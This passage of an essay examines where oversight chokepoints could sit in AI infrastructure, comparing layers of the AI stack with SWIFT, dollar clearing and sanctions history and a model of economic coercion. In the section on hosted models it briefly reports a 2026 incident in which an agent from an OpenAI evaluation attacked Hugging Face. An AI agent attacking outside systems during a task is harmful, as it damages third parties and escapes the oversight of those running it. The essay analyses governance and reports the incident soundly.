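# Building oversight chokepoints into AI infrastructure before societies depend on it

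## What a chokepoint is and where an AI service could have one

A chokepoint is a point in a network that most users must pass through, so whoever controls it can deny them access. The word comes from geography. Wood (2026), in *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power*, gives the Strait of Hormuz and the Suez Canal as traditional examples, narrow passages where a local crisis can raise energy prices and shipping costs far away. Political scientists have since extended the word to banking messages, chip manufacturing and internet traffic. AI services run through a chain of companies and machines that also has chokepoints. An oversight chokepoint would be a control point that lawmakers and engineers deliberately build into that chain so that an authorised body could inspect, limit or stop some use of AI. How well it could work depends a good deal on where in the chain they put it.

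### One request, layer by layer

Suppose the manager of a small hotel tells an AI agent to order a new pump for a broken dishwasher, spend no more than £150, and pay with the hotel's card. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose steps and then carries them out with tools such as a web browser. The job relies on the AI stack, meaning the layers that deliver AI, and a different party may hold each layer.

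Chips are the bottom layer. Their maker sold them some time ago, and it ordinarily learns nothing about the dishwasher order and cannot stop it. But the maker, or a government that licenses its exports, can refuse the next shipment, which limits how much AI a company or country can run at all. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that this makes chips an unusually good place for governments to intervene. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, sellers can withhold physical goods, officials can measure computing power, and a few firms dominate key steps of production. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to withhold because people can copy them.

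The chips sit in a data centre. Its operator can take the machines offline, which would stop the pump order and everything else running there. Whether the operator could also read the order depends partly on engineering. Cloud companies divide each machine among customers with software called a hypervisor. Some offer protected virtual machines that shield a customer's data from the hypervisor, but Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* that the standard kind protects only the main processor's memory, so the hypervisor can still read the memory of the AI chips, where the model runs. Their system, Omega, uses newer hardware to protect that memory too.

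Someone, most likely the company that supplies the model or the agent, rents those machines through a cloud account. The cloud company knows who pays and how much computing they use, and it can suspend the account. It has probably never heard of the hotel, so a suspension would affect the account holder's whole business and all its customers. The cloud company can also limit a customer's access to computing without suspending the account. Marciniak (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that a firm owning a cloud platform can reserve scarce processors for itself.

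The model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are another possible chokepoint. A developer that keeps every copy decides who may run the model. But anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model, whose weights are published, and its developer neither learns about the pump nor can stop the order. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for advanced AI, says public weights also let users train out whatever safeguards the developer put in.

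Many of the most capable agents call a hosted model, which runs on a vendor's servers, instead of running their own copy. Somebody could examine the manager's request in detail there. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), such a vendor typically holds the input and output text, the time, the session and the account. The vendor can warn the account's owner, slow the service down, suspend it or end it. But if the customer runs the agent on its own computers, the vendor can't observe what the agent does with the model's answers. It might see a page of dishwasher parts that the agent passed along, but not the purchase.

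The shop, by contrast, receives an order and some network traffic, neither of which identifies the vendor or the account behind the agent. Chocron and colleagues illustrate this gap with a real intrusion in 2026, when an agent from an OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed something odd in its evaluation. Nobody established whose agent it was until the two investigations connected.

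That picture assumes the customer runs the agent. Bodea and colleagues describe cloud platforms as the dominant way of deploying agents, and name Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that offer them. A company that hosts the agent, supplies the model and manages the connections to outside tools could follow the order from the first instruction to the checkout. The vendor may therefore know a little or nearly everything about the order, depending on a commercial arrangement that the hotel manager has probably never thought about.

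The last layer is the tools and the payment. The shop can turn the agent away. The card network handles details of the payer, the merchant and the amount, and it can decline the charge, but it has no particular reason to know that software placed the order. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) examined three measures that would give somebody in the chain this kind of missing information: identifiers that mark an agent's involvement in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs.

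Controls lower in the stack are generally less precise but harder to get around. A declined card blocks the purchase of one pump, and the manager can get around that with a phone call. A chip embargo doesn't single out any such purchase, but it can hold back a whole country's computing capacity.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, put numbers on part of this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to judge mergers. Take each supplier's market share in per cent, square it, and add up the squares:

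HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. The use of frontier models, the most advanced ones, scores about 1,150, equivalent to nearly nine equal firms. Cloud platforms score 1,410, or about seven. US agencies treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800. High-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, scores 4,174. Advanced packaging, the step that assembles the parts of a chip, scores 8,100, because one firm does close to 90 per cent of it. A single company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so that market scores 10,000. Akimitsu adds that the danger at these high scores is losing the input altogether. A price rise would barely matter, since each input is a small part of the final product's cost.

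By this measure, the layer where the request is most visible is among the least like a chokepoint, because if one vendor drops the hotel, the manager can try another. But the number of vendors can overstate a customer's choices. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and that all fifty of the top-ranked models come from those two countries. Someone who could compare prices from a dozen vendors might have perhaps two options if their government fell out with Washington. In June 2026 a US order to one developer, Anthropic, also cut off businesses that reached its models through other companies' clouds, because the legal duty fell on the developer.

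### How networks grow hubs

The idea that governments gain power from authority over the busiest points of a network owes most to *Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article by the political scientists Farrell and Newman. The article argues that imbalances between countries were growing. It disputes a common view of globalisation, in which trade and communication make countries so dependent on each other that none can put much pressure on the rest. Scholars who held that view expected the remaining imbalances to shrink over time.

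Their argument starts from network theory. A network consists of nodes, such as banks, computers or companies, and ties, which carry money, information or other resources between them. A node's degree is the number of ties it has, and a hub is a node whose degree is far higher than most.

One reason hubs appear is preferential attachment, in which a newcomer is somewhat more likely to connect to a node that already has many ties. In the simplest model, the chance is proportional to the number of ties, so a bank with 40 partners is twice as likely to attract the next newcomer as a bank with 20. Over time, that lead of 20 tends to grow into the hundreds, even if the larger bank is no better than the smaller one. Network effects also help create hubs. A payment messaging service that reaches every bank is more valuable than a better-designed one that reaches a tenth of them. Organizations at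 the center of a network also learn by doing. They come across more information and potential partners than others do, so others connect to them to get access to both.

Once a hub exists, it is hard to dislodge. A challenger must offer a better service and persuade many users to switch at about the same time. Farrell and Newman point to Facebook, which has held off rivals with better privacy because a user gains very little by switching alone. They also list Visa, Mastercard and SWIFT, the messaging cooperative that banks use for international payments, among the intermediaries that have become crucial to global finance.

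AI services may not concentrate for the same reasons. A bank joins SWIFT because other banks are on it, whereas the hotel gains little directly from other hotels using the same model. Cost is probably a bigger factor. Marciniak describes how developers must pay for processors, data, skilled people and electricity before they know what a frontier model will earn, and how firms that already own a cloud platform can spread that expense over many products. Marciniak also lists cheaper operation, smaller models and open weights as forces against concentration. Farrell and Newman's theory allows for economies of scale, so AI doesn't contradict it. But their claim that hubs entrench themselves looks stronger for chip production than for hosted models, where customers can switch more easily.

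### What a hub gives its holder

Controlling a hub brings two kinds of power, which Farrell and Newman named the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect. The panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else, is the power to learn what others do by watching traffic through the hub. The chokepoint effect is the power to cut others off from the network or penalise their use of it. In the hotel's case, a vendor gets the first power from its logs and the second from its ability to suspend accounts, provided that the manager has no comparable service to switch to.

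To use either power, a government needs jurisdiction over the hub, meaning legal or physical authority over it. It also needs domestic institutions able to act: a law that compels the operator, an agency with the staff to apply it, and no stronger domestic rule that forbids using the power. SWIFT's headquarters were in the European Union, near Brussels, but Farrell and Newman found that the EU's fragmented financial regulation kept it from controlling SWIFT except when its member states, prodded by the United States, agreed unanimously on sanctions.

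A large market does not make up for missing institutions. In an interview for Wilson Quarterly's *Panopticons and Chokepoints* (2020), Newman observed that China and Japan have big markets but, in many areas, lack the United States' leverage over global networks. Europe gained influence in finance when authority moved from national governments to the European Union, although its stock markets had not grown. The need for capable institutions is a fairly demanding condition for AI oversight, because a country could host enormous data centres and have no official with the legal power or technical competence to ask what runs in them.

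Farrell and Newman tested the theory on two networks. One was the financial messaging system SWIFT, where the United States and its allies met both conditions and used both effects. American officials searched SWIFT's records for terrorist financing, and in 2012 the United States and Europe together pressured SWIFT into removing Iranian banks. Authority over SWIFT was split between the two sides, so cutting a country off worked best when they agreed.

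The internet's designers meant it to have no centre, so that traffic could find its way around any blockage, but commercial growth gave it several. By the time of the article, about 300 undersea cables carried 97 per cent of the traffic between continents, and a few American companies handled a huge share of the world's data. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States made full use of this concentration for surveillance. Under its PRISM programme it could compel technology companies to hand over records on foreigners, and telephone companies such as AT&T gave it access to the cables.

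Yet the United States did not use the same position to cut other countries off. It had promised to keep online commerce largely free of government control, which left it few legal tools for ordering companies to exclude anyone. It also believed that an open internet spread democracy and suited American business, and it wrote exceptions into its Iran sanctions so that technology companies could keep serving people there. The United States and its allies therefore gained both effects from finance, but the United States gained only the panopticon effect from the internet.

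Farrell and Newman call their two cases a "plausibility probe", which seems the right description of how much they establish. The internet case is especially hard to interpret because a government that doesn't want to cut anyone off has little reason to acquire the means, so an outside observer can't tell whether it was unwilling or unable. The June 2026 order to Anthropic suggests that the restraint was never permanent. Export control law appears to give Washington the power over foreign users of hosted models that it lacked, or declined, with the earlier internet.

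The theory also has limits that matter for AI. Farrell and Newman expect little leverage where buyers have many suppliers and no central intermediary, as in the world oil market. Leverage also declines with use. In an interview published as *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence* (Krugman, 2026), Farrell said that the situation was never an equilibrium, because the more a power exploits its chokepoints, the more likely others are to defend themselves or retaliate.

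### Oversight, coercion and the same gate

Banks and technology companies built the hubs in the 2019 article for efficiency and market power, and governments only later discovered that they could use them for control. An oversight chokepoint would be built for oversight from the start. Its designers could decide in advance which layer it sits in, what it records, who may give the order to stop and how a user can appeal, while users still have other options. Bankers in the 1970s wanted a faster replacement for the telex and had no reason to ask such questions about SWIFT.

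Designing a gate still requires jurisdiction and institutions, and may also require creating the narrow passage itself. When a dozen vendors compete, no single one is a gate, but a government can get much the same effect by placing the same duty on every vendor under its authority. The duty won't cover vendors in other countries unless their governments join in. Farrell and Newman describe this problem for any network whose hubs lie in several jurisdictions.

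The proposal by Sastry and colleagues to govern AI through computing power shows how closely oversight resembles the powers described in the theory. They hope to gain visibility, the ability to track who develops and uses advanced AI, and enforcement, the ability to make people comply with rules about it. They also want to steer resources towards beneficial uses. Visibility is the panopticon effect used for an approved purpose, and enforcement can use the chokepoint effect. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that their approach could threaten personal privacy, leak sensitive commercial and strategic information, and concentrate power, and they want any controls to come with substantive and procedural safeguards.

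A hosted vendor might suspend an account to stop a fraud ring that uses an agent to telephone pensioners, or to cut off a foreign hospital because the vendor's government wants a concession in a trade dispute. The vendor uses the same command and software in both cases. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would restore access. If the suspension is oversight, the user gets back in by fixing the dangerous use, whereas under coercion the user or the user's government has to give up something else.

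Many real cases are harder. Under American pressure, the Dutch company ASML is not allowed to sell China its most advanced chip-printing machines, which makes it harder for China to catch up in AI. People in Washington and Beijing can sincerely disagree about whether this is a safety measure or an attempt to hold back a rival. Farrell, in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* (2026), writes that the Biden administration often tried to use chokepoints for good and seemed to have trouble understanding that others might doubt their legitimacy. The holder's own account therefore can't settle what a chokepoint is for.

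Outsiders can more easily check whether published rules confine the gate to named dangers, require evidence before anyone closes it and let the user appeal. They can also check who holds the gate, which matters because a company with competing products, a single government and a body answerable to several governments face different temptations. Even a well-run gate may alarm people who depend on it, because its rules or its holder can change. Farrell describes the outcome as an economic security dilemma, in which each country strengthens its own chokepoints to feel safer, the others feel threatened and do the same, and all of them end up less secure.

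## SWIFT and dollar clearing as control points

Governments have used private networks to monitor and block international payments for about twenty-five years, so there is a fairly long record of what they do with this power. Their two control points have been SWIFT and dollar clearing. SWIFT carries the messages banks send telling each other to move money. The money itself moves between accounts that banks hold with one another, and dollar payments almost always pass through accounts in the United States.

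### Messages and money

SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, belongs to its member institutions and is registered under Belgian law. Banks created it partly to avoid a chokepoint that another bank would control. In the early 1970s the First National City Bank of New York, now Citibank, was developing its own messaging system, and Farrell and Newman recount that European banks and the bank's American competitors worried about depending on it. They built a shared system instead. When SWIFT carried its first message in 1977, about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it had some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

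European competition law helped SWIFT grow. SWIFT had refused to admit La Poste, the French postal company, on the grounds that it was not a traditional bank. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT held a monopoly and had to open its network, after which more institutions joined and came to rely on it. Heath (2025), in *Constructing a global panopticon*, argues that legal interventions at critical points in SWIFT's history created the conditions for turning it into a weapon. The 1997 decision looks like a good example, because officials wanted fair access but made SWIFT a larger hub as a side effect.

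The central banks of the G10, a group of large industrial economies, jointly oversee SWIFT. The National Bank of Belgium leads, and the US Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank take part. SWIFT dates this oversight from 1998, when many important payment systems already depended on the network. The arrangement rests on memoranda of understanding, but the overseers want to put parts of it into Belgian law as a "legal backstop", as Nikolaï Boeckx, the Belgian bank's head of SWIFT oversight, explains in Financial Forum's *Swift cooperative oversight group operational risks high-level expectations (HLE)*. Their main concern is operational risk, such as hacking or network failure. Their remit doesn't cover whether a government should be reading the messages, as they had to explain in 2006.

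Suppose a coffee roaster in Istanbul owes $40,000 to a growers' cooperative in Ethiopia. The roaster's bank debits the roaster's account, but it can't send dollars directly to the Ethiopian bank, because foreign banks hold most of their dollars as balances at American banks. So the Turkish bank sends a SWIFT message to its correspondent, the New York bank where it keeps its dollar account. The correspondent deducts $40,000 from the Turkish bank's balance and pays the Ethiopian bank's own correspondent, also in New York, through Fedwire or CHIPS, the main American systems for large payments. That second correspondent adds $40,000 to the Ethiopian bank's balance and notifies it over SWIFT, and the Ethiopian bank credits the cooperative.

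Two American banks have handled the payment for a coffee sale in which no American took part. Each compares the names in the message with US sanctions lists and must stop the payment if it finds a match. Some dollar payments avoid American banks. If the roaster and the cooperative both banked with the same Turkish bank, it could move the dollars between their accounts on its own books, and Hong Kong has a local system for clearing dollars. But a bank that does much business in dollars will eventually need an American bank.

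A bank that loses access to SWIFT can still send payment instructions to its correspondent bank through slower and less secure channels. But if it loses its correspondent, it has no way to move dollars, even with access to SWIFT.

### The hunt for terrorist money

In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its records of payment messages. SWIFT refused, comparing itself to a telephone operator, and told the authorities to ask the banks. It gave way only after the attacks of September 2001, when the US Treasury concluded that it could compel SWIFT with subpoenas. SWIFT was badly placed to resist because it kept a backup of its records in Virginia, within reach of an American subpoena.

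The Treasury's searches, called the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program, stayed secret until the *New York Times* revealed them in June 2006. The newspaper also reported that SWIFT's executives had grown uneasy by 2003 and had won some limits, including an outside auditor and the right to station their own staff beside the analysts and block improper searches. A company had negotiated these safeguards in private, without any say from the public whose payment records could be searched.

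Three days after the story appeared, the central banks that oversee SWIFT explained why they had not intervened. According to the National Bank of Belgium's *Oversight of SWIFT* (2006), the subpoenas had no bearing on financial stability, and the overseers had no authority "either to approve or prohibit SWIFT's compliance". The U.S. Treasury's summary of the programme (2019) nevertheless mentions that a committee of major central banks oversees SWIFT, which may reassure readers more than it should.

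Europe gained its leverage on 1 January 2010, when SWIFT began processing messages in separate European and American zones. The US Treasury could no longer get all the data it wanted from within the United States, so it needed an agreement with the European Union. The two sides had signed one on 30 November 2009, a day before a new EU treaty gave the European Parliament a veto over such deals. The Parliament vetoed the agreement in February 2010 by 378 votes to 196, with 31 abstentions, according to Parltrack, a database of its proceedings. It accepted a revised version that July, which took effect on 1 August.

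### Who checks a search

Under the agreement, about once a month the Treasury asks SWIFT for four weeks of certain types of message from certain regions. Europol, the EU's police agency, gets a copy of the request with supporting documents and checks whether it is as narrow as possible. If Europol confirms that it is, SWIFT must hand over the data. SWIFT sends the messages in bulk, including those of people who are not suspected of anything.

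Before searching the data, a Treasury analyst must also enter a reason that links the search to terrorism. Overseers can examine the search live or afterwards, demand more justification and block it. SWIFT appoints three of them, who work full-time, and the European Commission appoints another. The Treasury doesn't pass on any search results until the overseers have finished their review.

The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) found that analysts ran 29,807 searches in the three years to November 2021. Overseers checked all of them, queried 697 and blocked 114, about one in 260, because the search terms were too broad. The low rate of blocking could mean that analysts were careful or that overseers were lenient, and we can't tell which from the rate alone. Still, this oversight is probably the best part of the system, because someone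 other than the analyst sees every search and can stop it.

Europol's check looks weaker. It took an average of two days to check each of 33 requests and never had to ask for more information. Europol also benefits from approving requests, since it receives almost half of the leads from the searches. During the same three years, it sent the Treasury 52 search requests of its own and forwarded 456 from member states. The European Commission found that Europol was doing its job fully, but stressed that cooperation on threats must stay separate from the checking.

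The review was based on limited evidence. Its team examined a sample of 20 searches and found no breach. If 14 per cent of all searches had broken the rules, a random sample of 20 would still contain no breach about one time in twenty, so the result can't rule out a fair amount of misuse. The team signed non-disclosure agreements, and the Treasury read the report before publication to remove classified or sensitive material. The Treasury also declined to publish detailed figures on how many messages it receives, arguing that terrorists could use them to work out which kinds of payment to avoid. To assess the programme's value, the team relied heavily on cases the Treasury had selected. American officials complained that European governments often didn't tell them whether the leads had been useful.

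The overseers also cannot see anything that happens outside the agreed system. In October 2013, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the US National Security Agency had been tapping SWIFT directly, the European Parliament asked for the agreement to be suspended. Its resolution was not binding, and the Commission said it had found no evidence of a breach and left the agreement in force.

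The EU had hoped to need less of this supervision. When the European Commission (2010) presented the agreement, it said it wanted to build an equivalent European system so that analysts could search European data in Europe. It shelved the plan in 2013. The bulk transfers continued, partly because Europe had no system of its own for searching the data.

### Cutting off banks

The campaign to disconnect Iran from SWIFT started outside government. United Against Nuclear Iran, an American pressure group led by prominent former officials, publicised that 19 Iranian banks and 25 other institutions used the network. In February 2012 a US Senate committee approved wording that would have let the government punish SWIFT for serving them. The EU, which had its own worries about Iran's nuclear programme, banned such services in March, and SWIFT complied. Its chief executive, Lazaro Campos, called disconnecting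 banks "an extraordinary and unprecedented step".

Iran's foreign minister made reconnection to SWIFT a top priority in the nuclear negotiations, and the 2015 deal provided for it. Up to this point, the cut-off worked much as an oversight measure should. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program, and most of its banks regained access.

In 2018 the United States left the deal and demanded that SWIFT remove the banks again, although international inspectors still reported that Iran was complying. The EU objected and extended a law that forbids European companies from obeying certain American sanctions. SWIFT suspended the Iranian banks anyway that November, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system.

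This counts against Farrell and Newman's suggestion that Washington might have struggled to act alone against firm European opposition because SWIFT is based in Europe. A likely explanation is that SWIFT and the banks that own it had more to lose from American penalties than from European ones. The episode also showed that a user could meet every condition for regaining access and then lose it again because the holder had changed its mind.

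Russia was a larger target with closer economic ties to Europe. After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the EU and its allies agreed to remove seven Russian banks from SWIFT, effective 12 March. They spared Sberbank, the country's largest bank, until June. They also spared Gazprombank, which handled payments for the gas that Europe was still buying, because cutting it off would have endangered Europe's heating.

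The EU has been extending the list ever since. In July 2026 it disconnected another 32 banks, according to the Ukrainian news site BlackSeaNews (*ЕС ввел санкции против Московской биржи*). In November the Commission's president announced a package that would remove about 60 more, according to The Brussels Times (*EU unveils new sweeping sanctions against Russia targeting banks, energy, sports*, 2026). The number of banks still connected suggests that the 2022 measures had left large gaps. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, call the effect of the sanctions after 2022 "somewhat muted". They attribute this partly to Russia's preparations, which began after it seized Crimea in 2014.

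### The dollar's longer reach

Removing a bank from SWIFT requires a Belgian company to act, and usually a European law. Cutting a bank off from dollar clearing requires neither, because the correspondent banks are American and must obey American law. According to a June 2026 legal note on Mondaq, which carries law firm commentary, a single transaction in dollars is enough to trigger a US investigation of a company and the blocking of its assets.

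BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, is the best-known example. Between 2004 and 2012 it moved more than $8.8 billion through the American financial system for US-sanctioned clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. The business broke no French or European rules, according to the governor of the Bank of France, but clearing the payments through American banks violated US sanctions. A New York correspondent bank would have stopped a payment if it had seen a blacklisted Sudanese company's name on it, so BNP Paribas's staff left such names out of payment messages. They also routed money through smaller regional banks, so that the American banks saw only payments between respectable institutions.

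In June 2014 BNP Paribas pleaded guilty and agreed to pay almost $9 billion. New York's banking regulator also barred parts of the bank from clearing dollars through its New York branch for a year. The ban may have frightened other banks more than the fine, because a big bank can survive a $9 billion penalty but would struggle to keep its international customers if it couldn't clear dollars.

American prosecutors could act in that case because the money passed through New York. Secondary sanctions don't require such a connection. If the Turkish bank makes a payment in euros for a blacklisted company, with no American bank involved, the United States may have no ordinary offence to prosecute, but it can still order American banks to close the Turkish bank's correspondent account. *Treasury Takes Action Against Violent Far-Left Terrorist Networks*, a 2026 U.S. Treasury announcement, warns that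 the Treasury can prohibit or restrict the US accounts of any foreign bank that knowingly handles a significant transaction for a person on the relevant list. Most banks would give up the customer long before the Treasury took that step.

### Ways round the hub

France, Germany and Britain tried to protect trade with Iran by founding INSTEX, a company meant to match payments so that no money had to cross the Iranian border, in January 2019. For instance, a European firm buying Iranian pistachios would pay a European firm that had sold medicine to Iran, and a sister company in Iran would match payments between Iranian firms in the same way. INSTEX completed one transaction, a shipment of medical goods in 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023. The bookkeeping was sound enough, but European companies with any business in America still feared secondary sanctions, which the new payment channel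 did not protect them from.

Russia's central bank began building a messaging system called SPFS in 2014. It can replace SWIFT for payments inside Russia but has spread much less abroad. In early 2024 the central bank counted about 160 foreign participants in 20 countries, compared with SWIFT's 11,000 institutions. Later that year the EU barred its own banks outside Russia from connecting to SPFS, and the US Treasury warned foreign banks that joining could expose them to sanctions. Like SWIFT, SPFS only carries messages, so it can't provide Russian banks with dollars.

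China's CIPS, which opened in 2015, is the most serious alternative because it settles renminbi payments as well as carrying messages about them. In 2024 it processed about 175 trillion yuan ($24 trillion), over 40 per cent more than the year before. CHIPS clears roughly $1.8 trillion each working day, so it processes as much in about three weeks as CIPS does in a year. Many banks that use CIPS still rely on SWIFT to communicate with it.

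CIPS works for a Russian importer whose Chinese supplier will take renminbi. It is less help if the supplier wants dollars or the supplier's bank fears US sanctions. In December 2023 the United States threatened secondary sanctions on foreign banks that supported Russia's military industry. Several Chinese banks then delayed or refused Russian payments, including some in renminbi. They had a payment route that avoided the dollar, but they did not want to lose their dollar business elsewhere.

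### What a designer could learn from payments

The Treasury's searches of SWIFT data have apparently stayed within counter-terrorism, at least up to 2021 and as far as outsiders can check. The agreement states that purpose, and the overseers can block a search that doesn't fit it. But governments decide what counts as terrorism. The *Terrorism Designations Primer*, a legal guide, notes that the US government once used terrorism designations mostly against militant groups abroad and has since applied them to drug cartels and Haitian gangs.

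In its 2026 announcement, the U.S. Treasury went further, using an executive order signed twelve days after the September 2001 attacks to sanction Autistici Inventati, an Italian group that provides web hosting and encrypted email, and Palestine Action, a British protest group that Britain had banned as terrorist. The Treasury says that it does not sanction political speech and that the Italian group served violent extremists. Whether or not the sanctions are justified, few people in 2001 would have expected the order to reach an email provider in Italy. A designer who wants an AI control point to cover only certain dangers would have to define those dangers precisely and give someone other than the control point's holder the power to change the definition.

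The purpose of the power to disconnect banks was even less fixed. Governments used it over Iran's nuclear programme in 2012 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The EU's July 2026 package added a power to bar transactions with whole countries if they host cryptocurrency platforms that help Russia evade sanctions. A Commission spokesperson said this would in effect exclude such a country from SWIFT, and that the EU had not yet used the power (InternetUA, *ЄС може відключати від SWIFT країни, через які Росія обходить санкції*, 2026). Many people would defend each of these steps, and the case for the response to the invasion was especially strong. Still, precedent seems to have made the later steps easier. SWIFT's chief executive called disconnecting banks unprecedented in 2012, and the EU now proposes it for 60 banks at a time.

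Safeguards came late. SWIFT ran for two decades before central banks formally oversaw it, and the Treasury searched its records for almost nine years before the agreement with Europe took effect. For much of that time, the people who might have objected didn't know about the searches, and once they did, they had little to bargain with until SWIFT moved its data. An AI company that keeps backup logs in a second country may likewise give a second government a way to demand them. Settling who may read those logs is much easier before anyone starts using them.

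European oversight worked best on individual searches, which an overseer could block within a day, and did much less for banks cut off from SWIFT. Bank Mellat, one of the Iranian banks cut off in 2012, persuaded an EU court in January 2013 that the EU had not justified the sanctions against it. The sanctions stayed in force while EU governments appealed. The bank won the appeal in February 2016, a month after the EU had lifted the sanctions under the nuclear deal.

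## How dependence strengthens a control point and makes it harder to use

If the hotel manager uses an AI agent only to order an occasional pump and the vendor suspends the account, the manager can order by phone instead. If the agent also runs the bookings, payroll and door locks, and the people who used to do that work have left, the same suspension could close the hotel. The vendor has the same power to suspend the account in both cases, but the hotel is more dependent in the second, meaning that it would lose more by doing without the service, even with the best available substitute.

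### Power as a gap

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) turns this idea into a model of how a dominant country puts pressure on others. The dominant country holds a chokepoint because it controls inputs that foreign firms need. Governments first set taxes, subsidies and restrictions for their own firms, knowing that threats may come later, when they can no longer change these policies. Then, before production begins, the dominant country makes foreign firms a take-it-or-leave-it offer. It demands a payment or a change in what the firm buys, and withholds its inputs if the firm refuses.

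A firm accepts only if complying leaves it at least as well off as refusing. Economists call this a participation constraint:

V − T ≥ V°

V is the firm's profit with access to all inputs, T is the cost of the holder's demand, and V° is the firm's profit without the holder's inputs, after it has rearranged its purchases as well as it can. Suppose an accounting firm earns £10 million a year using the holder's AI service and would earn £7 million with the best substitute. It will accept any demand that costs it less than £3 million. In the lecture slides *Geoeconomics*, Maggiori (2026) applies the same reasoning to American pressure on ASML over its sales to China. The United States can threaten ASML's access to American suppliers, so ASML will comply if losing the sales would cost it less than losing the parts.

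The holder's power is the gap between a foreign firm's profit with the holder's service and its profit without it, before the holder demands anything. The paper measures this gap as log V − log V°. The holder can widen it by making its own service more attractive or by making the alternatives worse. In the model it does both, steering foreign firms towards its own service and away from suppliers in their own countries.

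### What a small rival is worth

To estimate this gap from trade statistics, Clayton and colleagues assume that production has constant elasticities of substitution. The elasticity of substitution describes how readily buyers swap one supplier for another. If it is 5, a supplier that becomes 1 per cent dearer than its rivals loses about 5 per cent of its sales relative to theirs. With fixed spending shares for each sector, their measure is:

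Power = b/(1−b) × Σ S × 1/(1−h) × log[1 − F + F(1−w)^((h−1)/(e−1))]

The sum runs over sectors, which in their main estimates are financial services and everything else. For each sector, S is its share of the target country's spending on inputs, F is the fraction of that spending that goes abroad, and w is the fraction of foreign spending that the holder controls. The elasticity between foreign suppliers is e, and the elasticity between foreign and home suppliers is h. Finally, b describes returns to scale. They set it at 0.8, which multiplies the rest of the formula by four.

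Most of the interesting behaviour comes from one piece of the formula. When the holder withdraws, the cost of the basket of foreign supplies rises by a factor of

(1−w)^(−1/(e−1))

With e at 5, the exponent is minus a quarter. A holder with 85 per cent of the supply leaves 0.15, and the fourth root of 1/0.15 is about 1.6, so the basket costs 1.6 times as much. A holder with 95 per cent leaves 0.05, and the cost rises 2.1 times. The effect is much larger when suppliers are hard to swap:

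| Holder's share of foreign supply | Cost rises by a factor of (e = 5) | Cost rises by a factor of (e = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.4 | 4 |
| 85% | 1.6 | 6.7 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 20 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 100 |

For financial services the paper uses an elasticity of 1.78, close to the right-hand column, and for other goods and services it uses 6.

A supplier's small share of spending suggests that buyers find it expensive or a poor fit. If the only remaining supplier had 5 per cent of the market, firms must now rely almost entirely on a product they had barely thought worth buying. If it had 15 per cent, they were already finding it fairly useful. Maggiori gives a simplified version of the measure, without home suppliers, in which power in a sector is proportional to −log(1−w)/(e−1), where w is the holder's market share and e is the elasticity of substitution between suppliers. In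 this version, a rival that grows from 1 per cent of the market to 10 per cent halves the holder's power, whatever the elasticity. Growing from 10 to 20 per cent removes only another 15 per cent of the holder's original power.

In their magazine article of June 2026, Clayton and colleagues say that a rival with a 10 per cent share is enough for a medium-sized economy to withstand much of the coercion. "Much" seems to mean about half, and the remaining half could still hurt. Domestic suppliers also reduce the harm. Suppose a country spends 5 per cent of its input budget on AI services and buys four-fifths of them abroad, with e at 5 and h at 2.5. By the full formula, a holder with 95 per cent of the foreign supply could threaten the country's firms with losing about 10 per cent of their profits, and a holder with 85 per cent could threaten about 7 per cent. The figures for this country are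 invented, and the published estimates cover finance and trade in 2019, not AI.

The model also assumes that the target is small enough to switch providers without raising anyone's prices. That may be reasonable when one country changes its payment provider, but a small AI vendor can serve only as many customers as its chips allow. If a holder cut off a whole continent, a rival with a tenth of the market would probably run out of capacity within hours. The model also assumes that firms have time to rearrange their purchases. Immediately after a cutoff, the effective elasticity must be far lower than the one economists estimate from years of trade.

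### Why a holder might tie its own hands

Foreign governments can anticipate these threats. In the simplest version of the model, the holder takes the whole difference between the two profits, so the accountants make £7 million whether they use its service or not. Their government then has no reason to let them depend on it. It bans the service and subsidises a domestic one, and every other government does the same. The holder is left with no power, and the world is poorer than if the holder had never been able to make threats. Clayton and colleagues call this outcome stark, and in their general model countries only partly reduce their dependence.

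A holder can do better by promising to take no more than a fixed fraction of V. If it takes a tenth, the accountants pay £1 million and keep £9 million, which is more than they could earn without the service. Their government still discourages them from using it, but no longer bans it. The paper proves that in the simple model a sufficiently small fraction leaves the holder better off than making no promise, because it collects a little from many users when it would otherwise have no users to collect from. The other countries also gain.

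The proof assumes that the holder keeps its promise, but other governments will have noticed that Iran's banks lost SWIFT access for a second time in 2018. The result suggests that credible limits on the use of an AI control point would help keep people within its reach, but it doesn't show how to make those limits credible.

In the model, the holder of the control point wants concessions from foreigners, and its threat is credible because it loses nothing by shutting out one small foreign firm. An oversight body, however, would often be cutting off people in its own country.

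### Too early to know, too late to change

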